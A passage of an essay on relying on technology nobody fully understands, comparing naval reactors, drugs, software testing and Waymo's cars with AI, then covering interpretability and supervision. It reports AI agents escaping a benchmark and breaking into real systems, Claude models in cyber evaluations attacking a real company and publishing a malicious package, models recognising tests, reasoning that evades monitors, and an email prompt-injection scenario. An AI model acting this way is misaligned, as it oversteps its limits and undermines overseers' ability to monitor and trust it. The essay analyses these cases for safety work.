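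The calculation also treats all the reactors as alike. NASA counted 27 plant designs by 2003, so no single design has close to 7,600 reactor-years of operation. The new Columbia-class submarine's reactor will start with no operating record. The Navy's engineers can still learn from the older plants because they know which features the new one shares and can test the rest. They need to understand the internals to decide how much of the old record applies to a new machine.

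### Soviet submarines and an American army reactor

Soviet experience shows that small pressurised-water reactors are not inherently safe, and that a competent navy would not necessarily match the American record. Some of the Soviet submarines that had accidents used liquid metal as a coolant, which makes them a poor comparison, but others had pressurised-water reactors like the American ones.

In July 1961, the primary cooling loop of one of the Soviet submarine K-19's two reactors leaked and lost pressure in the North Atlantic. The builders had not installed a backup cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and improvised one from spare pipes, which brought the temperature down. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within about three weeks. In August 1985, workers were refuelling K-431 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, when they raised the reactor's lid too far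 and the control rods came up with it. The chain reaction restarted, and the explosion killed ten people.

An accident at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, had a similar cause. On 3 January 1961, someone pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The power surged and all three operators died. Pulling out a single rod could start a runaway reaction in that reactor, whereas Rickover's engineers had to design theirs to shut down safely with one rod stuck out.

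These accidents suggest that the Navy's record depends on more than the choice of reactor. Backup cooling, design margins, control over refuelling, crew training and the pressure to get ships to sea all differed. Comparing a few accidents can't show how much each factor mattered, but it does show that one organisation's good record doesn't establish that another can run similar machines safely.

The Soviet government also kept both submarine accidents secret for years. An outsider judging the Soviet navy by its published record in 1970 would not have known that K-19's crew had nearly lost a reactor. The US Navy faces more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the press, which is one reason to give its claims more weight.

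### The limits of testing software

The Navy needed 70 years to build its record, but engineers usually want to know whether a machine is safe before they put it into service. For some software, they can't find this out by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, both of NASA, showed why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The software that controls an airliner may be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running at once would still take about 34 years.

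One possible way round this is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, so their versions can fail on the same inputs. If the failures were unrelated, two versions that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together only once in 100 million. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 versions of a program each went through a million tests, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving the versions independent to the necessary standard would take as much testing as proving the reliability directly.

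Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their rule of thumb was that a system has roughly an even chance of running as long again without failing, if its failure-free running time is all that is known about it. A program that has worked for a year therefore has about a 50 percent chance of getting through the next one. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful development and mathematical proofs add some confidence. But they thought that such evidence, even combined with tests, could not show that a program fails only once in a billion hours, even if the program is that reliable.

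The same arithmetic applies to software that carries out separate tasks. To be 95 percent confident that its claims-reading program makes fewer than one serious mistake per million claims, an insurer has to see it process about three million claims without a serious mistake. If the program makes one, the number of claims needed rises to about 4.7 million.

The three million claims also have to be *representative* of the program's future work. If they all come from a dry summer, they are little help in predicting how the program will handle flood damage. Representative results are harder to get with AI models, because some behave differently when they are being tested. The claims must also be *independent*. A million near-copies of one claim add little evidence, because the program will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong.

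Someone also has to check the results. If the checkers miss half the mistakes, the insurer needs twice as many claims to support the same conclusion. At that volume, checking is a large job, and staff who have read thousands of correct results may stop looking carefully.

A new version of the program restarts the count. Suppose the program reads 10,000 claims a day and its maker updates it every 30 days. Each version handles 300,000 claims, so even a month without mistakes supports a bound of only one mistake in 100,000 claims. Engineers who understand the program may be able to show that an update can't affect the part that reads flood claims, and carry over the record for those claims. This is much harder with an opaque AI system, because retraining it to fix one fault can change how it handles unrelated tasks.

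### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on records of a treatment's results when they had no theory of how it worked. In October 1846 the Boston dentist William Morton used ether to keep a patient insensible during surgery. Surgeons adopted it within months, long before anyone could explain its effect. Researchers now know many of the molecules in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect, but still disagree about how those effects produce unconsciousness. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it, although how it works remains uncertain.

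Doctors can use such drugs because they know what dose works and what dose harms. With lithium, the two are close together: doctors usually aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and poisoning becomes likely above about 1.5. The first patient Cade treated improved greatly, then died of lithium poisoning in 1950. Regular blood tests later made the drug much safer. Doctors also check the kidneys and thyroid, which lithium can damage over the years. They can do all this without knowing how lithium affects mood, but they do need to know something about how the body gets rid of it, because a dehydrated patient may retain too much lithium on the usual dose.

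Anaesthetists can adjust the dose from minute to minute because they watch the patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure. In a study of about 600,000 operations at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd judged anaesthesia to be the main cause of death in one of every 2,680 operations. A French survey of deaths in 1999 put the rate of deaths due to anaesthesia alone at less than one in 100,000. The definitions differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the improvement. Better drugs, training, equipment and monitoring made anaesthesia safer, even though there was no settled theory of unconsciousness.

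It is hard to say which of these changes helped most. In 1993 Danish researchers reported a trial with 20,802 surgical patients, half of whom were monitored with a *pulse oximeter*, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Anaesthetists using it noticed many more episodes of low oxygen, but the trial found no difference in deaths. Deaths from anaesthesia were already so rare that 20,000 patients were too few to reveal a modest benefit. Hospitals use oximeters anyway because anaesthetists know that a lack of oxygen can damage the brain.

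Trials have the same weakness when researchers look for rare harms. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect one person in 1,000. The anaesthetic halothane, introduced in 1956, seemed safe until doctors reported cases of severe liver damage after operations. Estimates of the risk range from about one in 6,000 patients to one in 35,000. At the lower rate, a trial would need about 105,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore ask doctors to report suspected side effects after a drug is on sale. Many doctors don't, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug safely, but they can reveal a pattern that a trial was too small to detect.

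Drugs have two advantages over software in building a safety record. Lithium carbonate is the same compound it was in 1949, so every patient since then has added to the evidence. Patients also react separately, and doctors can often stop a treatment after the first cases of harm, whereas a fault in a program can affect every copy on the same day.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars' software relies heavily on neural networks, which learned from examples to recognise road users and predict their movements. Because nobody can list all the rules these networks follow, much of the debate about the cars' safety is about their crashes.

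*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers driving with no one behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The human figures come from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of streets in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive most. The researchers counted every crash that met their definitions, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers.

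According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 96 million miles to June 2025 than human drivers would have had, and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The second figure is more reliable because human drivers would have had hundreds of injury crashes over that distance, but only about two dozen serious ones. A few more serious Waymo crashes would change the first figure noticeably, though chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a large difference.

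Deaths are rarer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. Cars that caused some deaths would need to drive much further. Waymo's 96 million miles were therefore too few to show whether its cars were as safe as American drivers, and its cars had already been involved in fatal crashes that other drivers appear to have caused.

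Critics object that Waymo employees made the comparison and chose its methods. But Waymo publishes the data behind it and has to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did a second study using insurance claims, which people outside the company file. They found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in the same areas.

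Another objection is that the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Swiss Re partly answered this by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern safety equipment, and Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. Neither study compares Waymo only with sober, attentive drivers, which would be a fair test of whether the software drives better than a good driver. The average driver is a more relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because the taxis might replace journeys by all kinds of drivers.

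The record also applies mainly to the conditions in which Waymo collected it, which were city streets, mostly in good weather, with remote staff available to give advice when a car's software could not determine what to do. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public only in November 2025. It also updates its software often, so the total combines many versions, although strictly each new version should start with no record. Waymo's engineers can test a new version in simulations of past journeys before release, which justifies carrying over some of the record, but only for situations that the simulations reproduce well.

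A good average safety record can also hide a dangerous fault. During the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. None of the cars hit a child, so the cases did not appear in the crash figures. Some happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and in December the company issued a recall to correct the fault across its fleet. Later that month, a power cut darkened traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Human drivers also cope badly with dead traffic lights, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, as many Waymo cars did when they stopped at junctions and blocked the streets.

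## Whether the comparison with submarines and carriers holds for AI

Sailors, surgeons and taxi passengers all rely on things they understand only in part, and people often cite such cases to defend relying on AI. Their argument from precedent has two premises and a conclusion:

- People safely run machines that they do not understand.
- An AI system is a machine that people do not understand.
- Therefore its opacity is no bar to relying on it.

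Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer who works on AI, makes a cautious version of this argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute. A soldier had told him that recommending a plan to a commander because "the computer said so" would get him punched in the face. Hawkins understands why a commander would object, but takes some comfort that "we've been here before". Physicists have never explained the whole universe, he writes, yet soldiers calculate a mortar's trajectory without hesitation. He expects people to bring AI's errors down to an acceptable level in the same way, and wants military leaders to concentrate on reducing the risks until then.

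The comparison with a mortar doesn't quite hold for AI. Open questions in physics don't affect where a shell lands, but open questions about an AI model often concern what its user wants to predict, such as whether it will misread an order.

### Who lacks the understanding

The phrase "people do not understand" changes its meaning between the two premises. A submarine's cook doesn't understand the reactor, but the reactor operators know the physics and engineers ashore know the design. No single sailor understands everything on a carrier, but the crew know most of it between them. In both cases people used their knowledge of the internals to set limits, write procedures and train the crew. So an operator can safely lack knowledge that somebody else has already put to use, but it doesn't follow that a machine is safe when nobody has that knowledge.

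Drugs such as lithium are a better precedent for AI than submarines or carriers, because nobody knew how the drugs worked. But doctors learned the safe doses partly from patients' deaths. The claim that people safely run technology they don't fully understand also overlooks failures such as Three Mile Island, where the operators partly misunderstood the plant.

The claim that nobody understands AI also needs narrowing. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany told his audience that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, objects that these are two separate claims. A customer who sends text to a model and gets text back can't look inside it, but anyone who has the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, can read its internal state layer by layer. Biologists have had a complete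 wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. Henry thinks AI models are similar, in that people can inspect them without fully understanding them.

He is right that researchers can look inside the model. But recording every number in it does little to help someone decide whether to trust it until researchers can connect those numbers to what the model will do next.

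People can sometimes justify relying on a machine that nobody understands if they have other good evidence of how it will behave in the conditions where they will use it, and if they can catch its mistakes in time. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much that evidence can prove.

### Can reliability replace explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argues for reliability in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so demanding explanations could lead doctors to prefer a treatment with a plausible explanation to one that works better. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden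 death. In a large trial reported in 1989, patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) list things other than an explanation that can support trust in a medical program: checks that it does what its makers intended, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. But they don't think a reliable result settles what to do, because a doctor who trusts a program's diagnosis still has to consider whether the patient would want the treatment.

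Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often don't need an opaque model. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS, which can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues got about the same accuracy from three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. A defendant can check whether the court has counted the offences correctly, and anyone can object to the use of sex or age. She also distrusts explanations that a second program produces for an opaque model, because if they matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original.

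*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s that supports Rudin's argument. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler, readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the hospitals' records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so the researchers decided not to use it. More tests on the same records would have confirmed the network's accuracy without revealing the danger of sending asthmatic patients home.

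London could reply that the researchers had tested the wrong thing, because the network predicted deaths under existing care and hospitals wanted to change that care. A trial in which hospitals followed the network's advice could have exposed the fault without anyone inspecting how the network worked, although patients might have died in the process.

Rudin's advice is hard to fault where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, at least for decisions based on a table of facts such as age and past offences. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a letter or recognise a cyclist. London's argument is narrower than people sometimes assume, because he wants to restrict each system to the tasks on which people have shown it to be reliable. That could justify a program that looks for one disease in X-rays, but it gives much weaker support to a general chatbot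 that answers any medical question.

### Makers who cannot explain their own product

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that this lack of understanding of how AI works is essentially unprecedented. He wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. He compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, in which people set the conditions but don't design the result.

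The drug precedent undermines this less than it seems to, because a chemist knows exactly what lithium carbonate is. What isn't understood is how it acts in the patient's brain, which no company made, whereas with AI the part that isn't understood is inside the product. Beer is a closer precedent for makers not understanding their own product, since brewers grew yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. But yeast does much the same thing in every barrel, and a brewer can taste the result.

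Customers can't fully rely on an AI's maker for the expertise they lack. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer can trace the fault to a part and replace it. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) objects that people can't repair a technology they don't understand. That is a little too strong, since developers do correct faults by training a model further. But they have difficulty confirming that a fault is gone and hasn't merely stopped showing up in their tests.

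### When AI writes the software

When an AI model writes a program, somebody may need to understand both the model and the program. In February 2026 the blog Surfing Complexity collected three opinions on this. Simon Wardley thought it dangerous to build things without understanding the underlying mechanisms. Adam Jacob, a co-founder of the software company Chef, thought AI was too useful to give up, even though it leaves developers with less understanding of how their software works. The blogger added that the benefits exceed the risks, and a reader asked how anyone could know that. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, pointed out that Wardley's fear had in a sense already come true, because many developers misunderstand the processors and operating systems they depend on.

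Wardley answered that earlier delegation left a chain of people who understood the technology, such as the programmers who wrote a library that a developer uses. When developers accept AI-written code without reading it, he argued, they delegate comprehension as well as attention, and "there is no chain". They can ask the AI to explain the code, but they may get only a plausible account that it makes up afterwards. He also worried that people who skip the understanding will stop learning.

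Perens's examples therefore support Wardley as much as they count against him. The processor's designers understand it even if a developer doesn't. Wardley overstates the loss, though, because AI-written code is still text that a programmer can read, test and rewrite. The model's weights are much less readable. If a company has its programmers study the important parts of the code, it can maintain a succession of people who understand them. If it waits until the program fails, it may find that it has no one like George, the veteran telephone engineer, and never had anything like his binders.

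### How AI differs from a machine that engineers design

Rickover's engineers decided what each part of a reactor should do and then checked that it did. An AI model's makers choose examples and a measure of success, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. The measure can differ from what they wanted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for choosing which American patients should get extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But much less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but still missed this, and testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed it.

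AI models also lack clear operating limits. A lift cable that holds 630 kg will hold 400, so engineers can test the extremes and trust what lies between. Nobody can define a similar range of requests that a language model will handle well. It may solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Limits are even harder to set for *agents*, AI systems that act on computers on their own. Henry recounts an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a benchmark, a standard test of ability, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Developers can restrict an agent from outside, for instance by cutting off its internet access, but then they have to make sure that the restriction works.

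New versions of AI models arrive far more often than new reactor designs. Each new version restarts the count of failure-free use, and it can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. For example, developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring that caught most problems in an old version could therefore miss them in a new one.

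Another difficulty is that identical copies of a model tend to miss the same things, whereas a second sailor checking a valve may notice what the first one missed. Copies of ordinary software can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Human crews aren't fully independent either, since the operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake. But they made it 18 months apart, so there was time to warn the second crew, although no warning reached them.

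Some of the people who supply an AI system's inputs want it to fail. Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, and one message in a million would trick it into forwarding private files. Such a message might not turn up for years in ordinary correspondence, but an attacker who discovers it can send it to every user on the same day. Tests on ordinary email are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will do under attack. Navies have enemies too, but an enemy can't normally reach a reactor's controls, whereas anyone with the user's email address can send text to the assistant.

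Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

None of these problems is unique to AI, but they are harder to solve for AI. When a technology's record is thin or misleading, engineers usually study its design, as the Navy's engineers do when they decide how much of an old reactor's record applies to a new one. AI developers can do the same only to the extent that they can explain how their models work.

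### What interpretability can explain

*Interpretability* researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of their work concerns *neurons*, small units that each compute a number, called an activation, from the numbers they receive. Researchers once hoped to learn what each neuron does, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model.

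Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the older view. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others had misread the evidence. He now estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In a project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, about 1.7 percent of an older model's neurons were interpretable even by the most generous measure.

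Cammarata thinks some of the apparent muddle comes from neurons whose functions broaden during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that his percentages depend on what counts as one function.

Later work has tested parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because if the description is "Colorado", most random passages will have nothing to do with Colorado. A passage about Utah would be harder.

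In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron activates both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John, which makes sense because the neuron adds the word "John" to the output in both cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

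Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons in safety work. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than programs trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is an example of the repair problem, because an examiner who only asked the models questions could easily have believed that the knowledge was gone.

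Other researchers think the evidence does not yet justify the optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report published before the November papers, includes some of their reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers can explain less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. The two percentages are compatible because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function he can name, and naming a neuron's function is a small part of explaining how a model reaches an answer.

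Larger models make the task harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each *token* (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

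Knowing every sailor's job on USS *Harry S. Truman* might not have been enough to foresee that a sharp turn would send a jet out of the hangar. Similarly, researchers need to know how neurons work together, as well as what each one does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope, and studies one obstacle to it in a single-layer model.

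Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more limited goals. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that one of the newer tools can reveal concepts that a model is ready to put into words but leaves out of its answer.

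Interpretability tools are better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate that a model has harmful aims but says that failing to find any "tells us little". Similarly, the shipyard's tests of *Thresher*'s pipe joints could prove that some were bad, but not that the untested ones were good.

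### What safety research can offer

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not the exception many people think it is. Ordinary software and hardware surprised their makers long before machine learning, and large internet companies dependably run complicated systems that change constantly. One method these companies use is the *error budget*. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable, without having to argue for each delay. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a website can tolerate some failures, while safety engineers try to prevent a defined harm altogether.

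Boeing made a bad argument from precedent when it told regulators that the system behind the 737 MAX crashes had already worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version compared two sensors, but the airliner's relied on one. If a difference that small can make a precedent from the same manufacturer unreliable, a naval reactor's record is weak evidence about a language model.

Kroll and colleagues also point out that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. Their example, Chernobyl, is a poor one because its control rods were badly designed, but the lesson is sound and suggests a way to work around opacity. They recommend Nancy Leveson's STAMP method. If a hospital wanted an AI model to draft prescriptions, analysts using STAMP would first name the harm to prevent, such as poisoning a patient. They would then look for conditions that could lead to it, such as a wrong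 dose reaching the ward unchecked, and ask who could stop the dose and what that person would need to see. A pharmacist, for example, could reject a dose only if the screen showed the patient's weight.

The analysts can do all this without knowing why the model might suggest a wrong dose, but they need to know what kinds of things it might do. These are easy to list for a pump and much harder to list for an agent that can send messages and run programs. Kroll and colleagues don't settle whether such methods must change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples. They also warn that managers can't install a safety culture as they would an operating system. A company that copies the Navy's forms and slogans may gain little safety from them.

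They are less convincing when they dismiss the study of risk "from AI" as a distraction from real systems. The agents that got into Hugging Face were part of a real system, and preventing a repeat requires examining both the agents' behaviour and the barriers around them.

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich draws on the studies of aircraft carriers to argue that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization. The AI should watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, pass problems to the people best able to handle them and behave in ways the team can predict. He also suggests combining several different models, so that one model's error is less likely to go unnoticed. That should help, but programs written by separate teams have turned out to share faults, and models trained on similar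 data may too.

Dietterich thinks people should not use AI where the organisation around it can't be made reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all its alarms. Dietterich could imagine the force managing this if staff checked every alarm before anyone acted on it. But an American police officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check a match, so he could not imagine the same system working in a body camera.

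His boldest suggestion is that an AI system should monitor its human colleagues for overconfidence and inattention, and be able to halt operations. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck can do this, and it works because a jet can nearly always circle and try to land again. An AI system could have the same power where a mistaken halt would waste only a few minutes. During a missile attack or surgery, a mistaken halt could kill someone, so the team would need to be able to overrule the AI immediately.

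## Running work that depends on an opaque AI system

Most organisations that use AI have to supervise it, and few will soon let it stop the work of human staff. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft 10,000 letters a month to people who have made claims. A serious mistake, such as telling a customer that her policy doesn't cover flood damage when it does, could leave her unable to repair her house. Nobody can fully explain why the model writes what it does, so the insurer needs a way of working that stays safe when the model is wrong. It can borrow most of the steps from reactors and aircraft carriers, although there is much less evidence about how well those steps work with AI.

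### Define the permitted tasks

Reactor crews work within limits that engineers set in advance. The insurer can't calculate such limits for a language model, but it can write a list of permitted tasks. The list might let the model draft letters about burst pipes and storm damage, but not letters that refuse a claim or answer a solicitor. If the model can act as well as write, the list has to cover the files, accounts and computers it may use. The insurer should also enforce the list with controls outside the model, for example by not giving it a password for the payment system.

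Anthropic learned in 2026 what can happen without such a list. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company behind the website was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and broke into its systems. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

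Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules it has since adopted for itself and its outside testers. Every prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the off-limits parts of the network. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the test, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to think that everything it finds is simulated. Before each evaluation, testers must also check the connection, as a second sailor checks a valve before a pump starts, and confirm that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another.

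Written limits help, but a model may ignore them. When Anthropic re-ran parts of Opus 4.7's test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. But in a simulated exercise that could only be solved by breaking the stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. The insurer therefore needs to keep the password from the model as well as give it the list of limits.

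### Teach people how the model fails

The Navy teaches reactor operators about the faults they are likely to meet. The insurer's staff likewise need to know that the model sometimes invents clause numbers or confuses storm damage with flooding, and that it words its letters just as confidently when they are wrong. Trainers can teach with faulty drafts from previous months, then test people on faulty drafts they haven't seen.

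A general course on using AI may not be enough. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60 percent of those who used it after a short training session on how to get good results from it. This suggests that teaching people to use a model well can make them trust it too much. The experiment doesn't show that teaching people about a model's failures is useless, because GPT-4 is now an old model and the session was not mainly about its failures.

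### Check the drafts by independent means

Suppose 2 percent of the 10,000 drafts, or 200, are seriously wrong. A checker who catches 90 percent of them lets 20 through. If the checker's attention slips and they catch only 60 percent, 80 get through. The insurer may not notice, because it sees only the errors the checker catches. Those fall from 180 a month to 120, which makes the model look as if it has improved.

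| | Serious errors in the drafts | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| One checker who catches 90 percent | 200 | 20 |
| One checker who catches 60 percent | 200 | 80 |
| Two checkers who each catch 90 percent and miss different things | 200 | 2 |
| Two checkers who share most of their blind spots | 200 | 16 |
| A better model and one checker who catches 60 percent | 50 | 20 |

A second checker helps much less if both checkers miss the same errors. If the second also catches 90 percent, and is no more likely than usual to miss what the first one missed, only two of the 200 errors remain. But suppose 16 of the 200 can't be detected from the letter alone, because the letter quotes the wrong policy in fluent and sensible prose. The first checker misses those 16 and four others. The insurer then pays for about 500 hours of second reading, at three minutes a letter, which catches only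 the four and leaves the other 16.

Asking the model whether its own letter is correct is a poor check, because its answer may depend on the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. It could then give false reassurance, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did. The insurer would do better to use an ordinary program to compare every sum and policy number with its records. For the riskiest letters, someone can also read the claim and decide what the customer should get before seeing the draft.

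After the break-ins, for example, Anthropic tested new monitors that read the records of past runs, including the model's reasoning. They would have caught most of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. A monitor that also checked the network traffic would have had evidence that didn't depend on the model's account.

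The insurer can plant errors to find out how many the checkers miss. If trainers mix 100 faulty letters into a month's drafts and the checkers find only 63, they are missing too many. Airports run a similar test by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The insurer should tell the checkers that trainers write the planted letters, so that the checkers don't blame the model for them. It should also make sure that none of these letters goes in the post.

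### Proofs that a computer can check

For some software, people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI or relying on a tired reviewer to spot mistakes. A mathematical proof can show that a program never does a certain thing, and another program, called a *proof checker*, can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, no matter who wrote the proof. Similarly, finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number is hard, but anyone who has them can check the answer by multiplying.

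Experts used to need years to write such proofs. The best-known one, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are software that other programmers reuse. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. One proof shows that test programs using a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is far more inputs than anyone could test.

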